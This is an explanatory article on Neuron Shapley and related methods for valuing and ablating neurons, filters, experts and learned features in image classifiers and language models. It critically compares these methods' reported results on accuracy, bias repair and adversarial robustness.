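With a different metric, the same method finds filters that matter for only one class. Ghorbani and Zou set V to the network's recall on that class, the share of its images that the network recognises. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, since removing those would harm every class. In their reported results for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 filters for each class sharply reduced its recall and left overall accuracy intact. The Shapley ranking was more effective than rankings by the size of a filter's weights, the strength of its response or its leave-one-out score.

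Class-specific filters were more common in the deeper layers. One of the critical filters for zebras responds to diagonal stripes. Of the critical filters for dumbbells, one responds to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that the second dumbbell filter matters because photographs of dumbbells often show someone lifting them. If so, the network recognises dumbbells partly by the people lifting them, which a user might want to know before relying on it.

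These tests used only 25 images per class to value the filters and another 25 to measure the effect of removing them, so each image in the second set accounts for four percentage points of recall.

### Comparison with neuron conductance

The main rival in the paper is neuron conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, developed to explain individual predictions. The method gradually changes a baseline input, such as a black image, into the actual image, and adds up how much of the change in the output passes through a given neuron. If F is the output, y is the neuron's activation and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, the conductance is

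$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

For example, suppose y = 2x, the output is y capped at 1, and x rises from 0 to 1. At x = 1, a small change in y has no effect on the output, so the gradient there is zero and the neuron looks useless. Along the path, however, the output rises with y until it reaches the cap, and the conductance is 1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues use this example but print "max" where the cap requires "min".)

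On a sample of 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues had to remove an average of only 3.7 high-conductance filters to change the network's prediction for an image. Ghorbani and Zou needed a ranking for the whole network, so they averaged conductance over images. Using that ranking, they had to remove 59 filters to reduce Inception-v3's accuracy to chance, about twice as many as with Neuron Shapley. Removing the 10 filters ranked highest for the carousel class reduced recall to 64% with conductance and 20% with Neuron Shapley. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 40% and 8%, respectively.

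A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper objected that they had calculated conductance from 100 images but Shapley values from 25,000. With 1,000 classes, 100 images can't include one per class. Ghorbani and Zou answered that Dhamdhere and colleagues had also used 100 images, and that with these image counts the two methods took about as long on a cluster of 100 machines, 19 hours for conductance and 21 for Neuron Shapley. They also tried conductance with 200 images, which lowered the number of removals needed only from 59 to 57.

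The argument from equal computing time is weak, because the 19 hours came from a slow implementation that processed each filter separately. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, had already shown that conductance reduces to the formula above, which standard software can calculate in about the same time as ordinary gradient scores for inputs. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the filters. At 50 steps per image, 100 images need 5,000 forward and backward passes, and all 25,000 would need 1.25 million.

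Neuron Shapley required far more computation. The appendix describes 3,000 orders, with up to about 1,500 removals in each and 128 images per removal, or up to about 576 million forward passes. The paper gives a total of 45 million, which doesn't follow from those factors. By either count, computing conductance on every image would have taken a small fraction of the computation.

The test with 200 images is better evidence, since it suggests that more data would not have helped conductance much. But it only doubled the sample, and an equal comparison would have required a 250-fold increase. In the carousel test, both methods used 25 images, but the test covers only one class.

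The tests also favour Neuron Shapley because they measure accuracy after mean ablation, which is what its scores estimate. Conductance measures influence on an output score relative to a black image. Within each layer, its values add up to the full change in output, so a filter in a narrow layer tends to get a larger share than one in a wide layer. Neuron Shapley divides a single total among the filters of all layers, which makes comparisons between layers more meaningful. The results therefore support using Neuron Shapley to find filters whose removal damages accuracy, but they don't show that it explains individual predictions better than conductance does.

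### Interactions between filters

Ghorbani and Zou argue that Neuron Shapley captures interactions between neurons, and give the example of a network that performs well only when two neurons are both present or both absent. Let V be 1 in those two cases and 0 when only one neuron is present. Starting from the full network, removing either neuron lowers V from 1 to 0, a contribution of 1. Removing the other then raises V back to 1, a contribution of −1. Each neuron is removed first in half of the orders, so its contributions average to a Shapley value of zero.

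A neuron that does nothing would also have a value of zero, but removing either of these two ruins the network, so leave-one-out would give each a score of 1. The Shapley formula counts every case, as Ghorbani and Zou point out, but here the cases cancel out. The example supports a warning from a reviewer of their paper that averaging over coalitions can hide interactions and that a neuron with a value of zero may still be important.

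In a network as fragile as Inception-v3, however, such a pair would be easier to detect. Consider a simplified network that works until 10% of its filters are gone and then dies. A given filter is removed before that point in 10% of the orders, and on average there is then a 5% chance that its partner has already gone. The scores per filter, in percentage points, would be:

| Effect of removal while the network works | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
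|---|---|---|
| A single filter costs 10 points | 10 | 1 |
| Two filters cost 10 points if exactly one is gone | 10 | 0.9 |
| Two filters cost 10 points only if both are gone | 0 | 0.05 |

The pair from the paper's example now scores almost as high as the single filter. In the pair at the bottom of the table, where each filter can replace the other, each gets only a twentieth of the single filter's value. If the network didn't fail early, each would get half, like the duplicate training points A and B. In this case, Neuron Shapley undervalues duplicates much as leave-one-out does.

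Large language models can depend on neurons in a similar way. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified sets of critical neurons in several models and found that masking any one neuron had little effect, while masking the whole set made performance collapse suddenly. Individual scores can't fully describe such a set. Another reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper noted that the method scores filters individually but most of the experiments remove them in groups, and suggested comparing the method with feature-selection methods. The published paper doesn't include that comparison.

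## Removing neurons to repair a model, and what came after

A filter can have a negative Shapley value, meaning that on average the network scores better without it. Ghorbani and Zou used these values to repair two trained networks. For each, they chose a metric that reflected the fault, found the filters that contributed most to it, and switched them off without retraining the rest.

### Repairing a biased classifier

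The biased network, the SqueezeNet gender classifier, was 98% accurate on CelebA's celebrity photographs but did much worse on Black women in PPB, a set of faces that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used to test commercial gender classifiers. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on PPB as the metric V and calculated the filters' values on half of the images. They then ablated the filters with the most negative values and tested the network on the other half.

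| Group in PPB | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 54.7% | 81.9% |
| All four groups | 84.9% | 91.7% |
| The other three groups (calculated) | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The last row follows from the other two if the four groups are equally large, as Ghorbani and Zou describe them. Ghorbani and Zou also report a substantial improvement for white women, so accuracy for men must have fallen. Part of the repair may therefore be a general shift towards predicting "female". Moving the classifier's decision threshold could produce a similar shift without removing any filters, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. Accuracy on CelebA fell slightly.

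Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on PPB as the metric, not the disparity between groups. Raising accuracy also narrowed the disparity here because Black women accounted for three-quarters of the errors. In another network, removing a filter could raise accuracy by four points for white men and lower it by three for Black women. The filter would look harmful under this metric, but removing it would widen the gap. Ghorbani and Zou could have used the gap itself as the metric, or the accuracy for the worst-served group.

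The repair also required labelled PPB images. Someone with those images could instead fine-tune the network by training it a little further on them. Ghorbani and Zou argue that switching off filters is faster and easier than retraining and doesn't need a large training set. But they didn't compare the repaired network with one fine-tuned on the same images, so it is unclear whether the repair is better. They also don't count the search for the filters when they argue that the repair is faster. On SqueezeNet, TMAB-Shapley needed up to about 10,000 samples for most filters.

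Neuron conductance, the gradient-based alternative, raised accuracy on PPB to only 88.7% after removing 105 filters, far more than Neuron Shapley removed. Both methods used the same half of PPB, so this comparison avoids the unequal image counts that weakened the ImageNet comparison.

A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper asked whether the images that activate the "unfair" filters show what those filters detect. Ghorbani and Zou don't answer this in the published paper. In an appendix, they say that some SqueezeNet filters respond to skin colour, face angle or the amount of hair, but these are among the filters that matter most for classifying gender, not the ones removed in the repair.

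### Repairing a vulnerability to attack

An adversarial attack changes an image so slightly that people don't notice, yet the network misclassifies it. Ghorbani and Zou attacked Inception-v3 with projected gradient descent, altering each image in small steps to push the network towards a randomly chosen wrong class. They allowed 30 steps and let each pixel change by at most 16/255 of the brightness range. Their metric was the attack's success rate minus the network's accuracy on unaltered images, so a filter with a high value helps the attack more than ordinary classification.

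Removing the 16 filters with the highest values reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. Choosing filters by conductance instead required 20 removals for the same protection and left the network 53.2% accurate.

However, the attack images had been made for the original network, so the 0.1% describes protection only against those images. Another reviewer pointed out that resisting them is much less surprising than resisting a new attack designed for the repaired network. Ghorbani and Zou concede that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can still defeat the repaired network.

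Ghorbani and Zou also tested the repaired model against "black-box" attacks, using images that had been prepared on networks with other architectures. The attacks' success rate fell by 37% on average, though they don't give the starting rates or specify whether the 37% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. They suggest that the repair protects against such attacks.

One reviewer disputed the term "black-box". A black-box attacker normally can't see the network's weights but can submit images and observe the predictions, and many known attacks use those predictions. The experiment didn't appear to include any such attacks, so the reviewer still considered the claim potentially misleading after reading the authors' reply. The other reviewer called robustness against one specific attack "practically useless".

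### Predicting the effect of ablations

Both repairs rely on causal scores, which measure how much the filters affect a metric but not what they compute. Ghorbani and Zou liken this to finding which part of a car has failed, and advise using Neuron Shapley alongside other interpretation tools. A causal score may be enough for a repair if it predicts the effect of removing several filters at once, which a Shapley value doesn't directly do.

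Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, addressed the prediction problem directly. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works on one image at a time:

1. Pick a random 5% or 10% of the network's components, such as its filters, and set their weights to zero.
2. Record the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.
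3. Repeat this 50,000 to 200,000 times, depending on the size of the network.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of components still working.

Each coefficient estimates how much one component adds to the margin. It is close to a semivalue computed only over coalitions with 90% or 95% of the components. In a network as fragile as Inception-v3, the smaller coalitions contribute almost nothing to the Shapley value either, so the two methods would probably produce similar rankings for the same metric.

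Shah and colleagues tested the coefficients by using them to predict the effect of new random ablations. With 5% of a ResNet-50's 22,720 filters ablated, the predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins. Leave-one-out scores, the best of the four alternatives they tried, reached 0.34, and conductance did poorly. They cite Neuron Shapley but didn't compare their method with it.

They then used the coefficients to edit models. For each edit, they compared the coefficients on a few target images with those on ordinary reference images, and ablated the components whose coefficients differed most. The table gives accuracy on the images each edit was meant to affect.

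| Purpose of the edit | Components ablated | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% | 20% |
| Help the worst-served group in Waterbirds | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| Help the worst-served group in CelebA | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| Ignore a trigger planted in the training images | 25 | 37% | 84% |
| Ignore misleading text added to photographs | 300 | 51% | 89% |

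The two group edits needed only 20 labelled examples from each group, and Shah and colleagues describe the gains as comparable to those of specialised training methods. However, the CelebA edit reduced overall test accuracy by 5%. Shah and colleagues found the components for the last edit using synthetic text, but removing them also raised accuracy on photographs with real misleading text, from 54% to 86%. This is better evidence of a repair than Ghorbani and Zou's test with old attack images, although it doesn't test the edited network against an attacker who adapts to it.

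Shah and colleagues warn that ablating a component is different from removing it. Setting a component to zero gives the later layers inputs unlike those in training, so the resulting score measures how the network responds to that disturbance. Mean ablation makes the disturbance smaller but doesn't eliminate it, because a filter fixed at its average can still produce combinations of signals that no real image would. A filter may therefore look critical partly because later layers handle these unfamiliar inputs badly.

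Shah and colleagues also doubt that ablation is the best way to edit a model, and suggest using their scores to guide fine-tuning. Researchers dispute whether locating a behaviour helps with changing it. Shah and colleagues cite Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that locating a fact inside a language model doesn't necessarily help with editing that fact.

### Shapley values in larger models

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues applied Shapley values to networks of very different sizes, starting with small ones of 200 hidden neurons that recognise handwritten digits. When training penalised large weights, removing the 40 most valuable neurons reduced accuracy to chance. Without the penalty, the same removal left accuracy at 50%. The penalty thus made the networks more dependent on a few neurons. Dropout had the opposite effect on Ghorbani and Zou's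 SqueezeNet, making it less dependent on a few filters.

Their largest network was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each. An expert is a subnetwork, and in every layer the model sends each piece of text to two of the eight. Treating the 256 experts as the members of the group kept the calculation manageable, but scoring 1,000 random orders still took nearly nine days on one graphics processor. They measured performance on three kinds of arithmetic, on identifying five languages and on naming capital cities.

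In the early layers, largely the same experts mattered for every task, but in later layers the important experts differed between arithmetic, language and factual knowledge. Removing one expert near the input lowered average accuracy by 16%, from an initial 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference.

Dixit and colleagues also tested the arithmetic ranking on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that they hadn't used to calculate the values. The full model solved about 65% of them. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing the single highest-ranked one. Removing the top 40 lowered accuracy to zero. The ranking therefore applied to a new task, at least for the most important experts. It was less reliable for the lowest-ranked experts. Removing the lowest one slightly improved accuracy, but removing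 the lowest five reduced it by 4% on average.

Like Ghorbani and Zou's method, this analysis shows what a unit contributes but not how, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that individual values can't show whether two units do the same job.

In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) used Shapley values to protect filters instead of removing them. A network that learns several tasks in sequence tends to lose its earlier skills as new training overwrites its weights. After each task, the researchers estimated the filters' values with an algorithm modelled on TMAB-Shapley and froze the most valuable ones, so that later training could change only the rest.

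They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into ten tasks and trained a ResNet-18 on one task after another. When told at test time which task an image belonged to, the network reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for the best rival that also stored no old images. Without that information, the rival reached 38.4%. The paper gives two figures for its own method in this setting, 41.3% in the main results and 39.4% in a table of computing requirements, so its lead is either 2.9 points or 1.0.

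Vahedifar and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the Shapley ranking. They compare their method with Winning SubNetworks, which also freezes part of the network after each task. It reached 48.7% on the ten ImageNet tasks when given the task's identity. But Winning SubNetworks chooses what to freeze by learning a mask during training, so the two methods differ in more than how they rank filters. Freezing the same number of filters, chosen at random or by the size of their weights, would isolate the effect of the ranking.

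### Neurons that share a signal

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, tried a repair closer to Ghorbani and Zou's on the language models GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza ran pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences through each model and recorded the outputs of its attention heads, the units that move information between words. A separate classifier, called a probe, learned to tell from these outputs which sentence in each pair was stereotypical. It was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama.

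D'Souza calculated Shapley values for the heads, and then for individual neurons within the top 10% of heads, using the probe's accuracy as the metric. Removing about 5% of the neurons from the recordings lowered the probe's accuracy to chance. But switching off the highest-valued neurons in the language models themselves barely changed their preference for stereotypes. A neutral model would rate the stereotypical sentence as more likely in 50% of pairs. GPT-2 did so in 55.97% of pairs before the neurons were switched off and 55.85% after, while Llama's rate fell from 58.22% to 57.68%.

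D'Souza's explanation is that many neurons carry the same information, so the model can do without any small set of them. A probe could identify stereotypes with 73% accuracy even from GPT-2's initial representations of the words, before any attention head had acted on them. The choice of metric may matter as much, because D'Souza's Shapley values measured how much each neuron helped the probe, and a probe can rely on information that the model itself doesn't use. Ghorbani and Zou instead scored the network's own output. Shapley values for the model's own preference might still find more influential neurons.

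Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, also found signs of shared signals. They studied how five language models copy a website's name or internet address from a record in the prompt. They ablated attention heads and the neurons inside them one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer dropped. They ranked the neurons by this drop and also by correlation, meaning how well a neuron's activity reveals that the model is performing the task. The same neuron ranked first by both measures in only one of the five models.

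For each model, Kadir and colleagues then built two detectors of the task, one from the top neuron in the ablation ranking and one from a few whole heads. The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The new data came from an independent collection of internet records.

| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings | One neuron, original data | One neuron, new data | Whole heads, new data |
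|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

In three models, a single neuron did almost as well as the whole heads on the original data, even though the rankings differed on which neuron mattered most. Kadir and colleagues consider this consistent with several neurons carrying overlapping versions of one signal. On the new data, the single-neuron detectors fell below chance in three models, so even a neuron that performs well in one test may perform poorly in another.

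The choice of heads was not unique either. A second search, which removed heads in growing groups, found only three to five of the 20 heads that the first search had selected, yet removing either set did equal damage. More than one list of "responsible" components can therefore be correct about their effect. Kadir and colleagues ablated neurons one at a time, which can miss duplicates, and they recommend joint ablations as a next step. Shapley sampling already includes joint ablations, but in a fragile network duplicates still receive very little credit.

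### From neurons to learned features

Shared signals are one obstacle to repairing a model by removing neurons. Another is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) trace it to superposition in their survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction that spans many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

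For example, suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, with these activations:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Setting neuron 1 to zero erases A, but it also removes a quarter of the squared strength of B and C. No choice of neuron removes A alone. If the filters that made Inception-v3 vulnerable to attack also had other uses, that would help explain why removing them reduced ordinary accuracy by seven points.

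Many researchers have therefore moved from neurons to learned features. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the recorded activations of a larger model. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of features z, and then reconstructs x from them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

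Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the autoencoder learns the matrices W and offsets b. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use only a few features at a time. In the example, an ideal autoencoder would learn one feature for each concept, so an analyst could subtract A's contribution without affecting B or C. D'Souza proposes this approach for stereotypes. It can require a lot of computation, since Sawant and Krejčí report that fully separating the concepts in the largest models may take tens to hundreds of millions of features.

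Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested how well such features suit coalition methods in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed different subsets, and measured the effect on the language model's behaviour. They then calculated how much of the variation remained unexplained when they added up the features' individual effects.

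Ma and colleagues compared the learned features with random mixtures of the same features. Adding up individual effects was more accurate for the learned features in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. When Mistral-7B had to make verbs agree with their subjects, for instance, this left 2% of the variation unexplained for learned features and 12% for the mixtures. The researchers didn't compare the features with the models' neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how much is gained by replacing neurons with features.

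Accounting for interactions between pairs of features still improved the predicted ranking of new combinations in all 18 cases. The average rank correlation rose only from 0.978 to 0.996, because individual effects already predicted the order well. The gain was larger when Ma and colleagues combined features to steer a model's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Including pairs raised the rank correlation there from 0.587, with individual effects alone, to 0.779.
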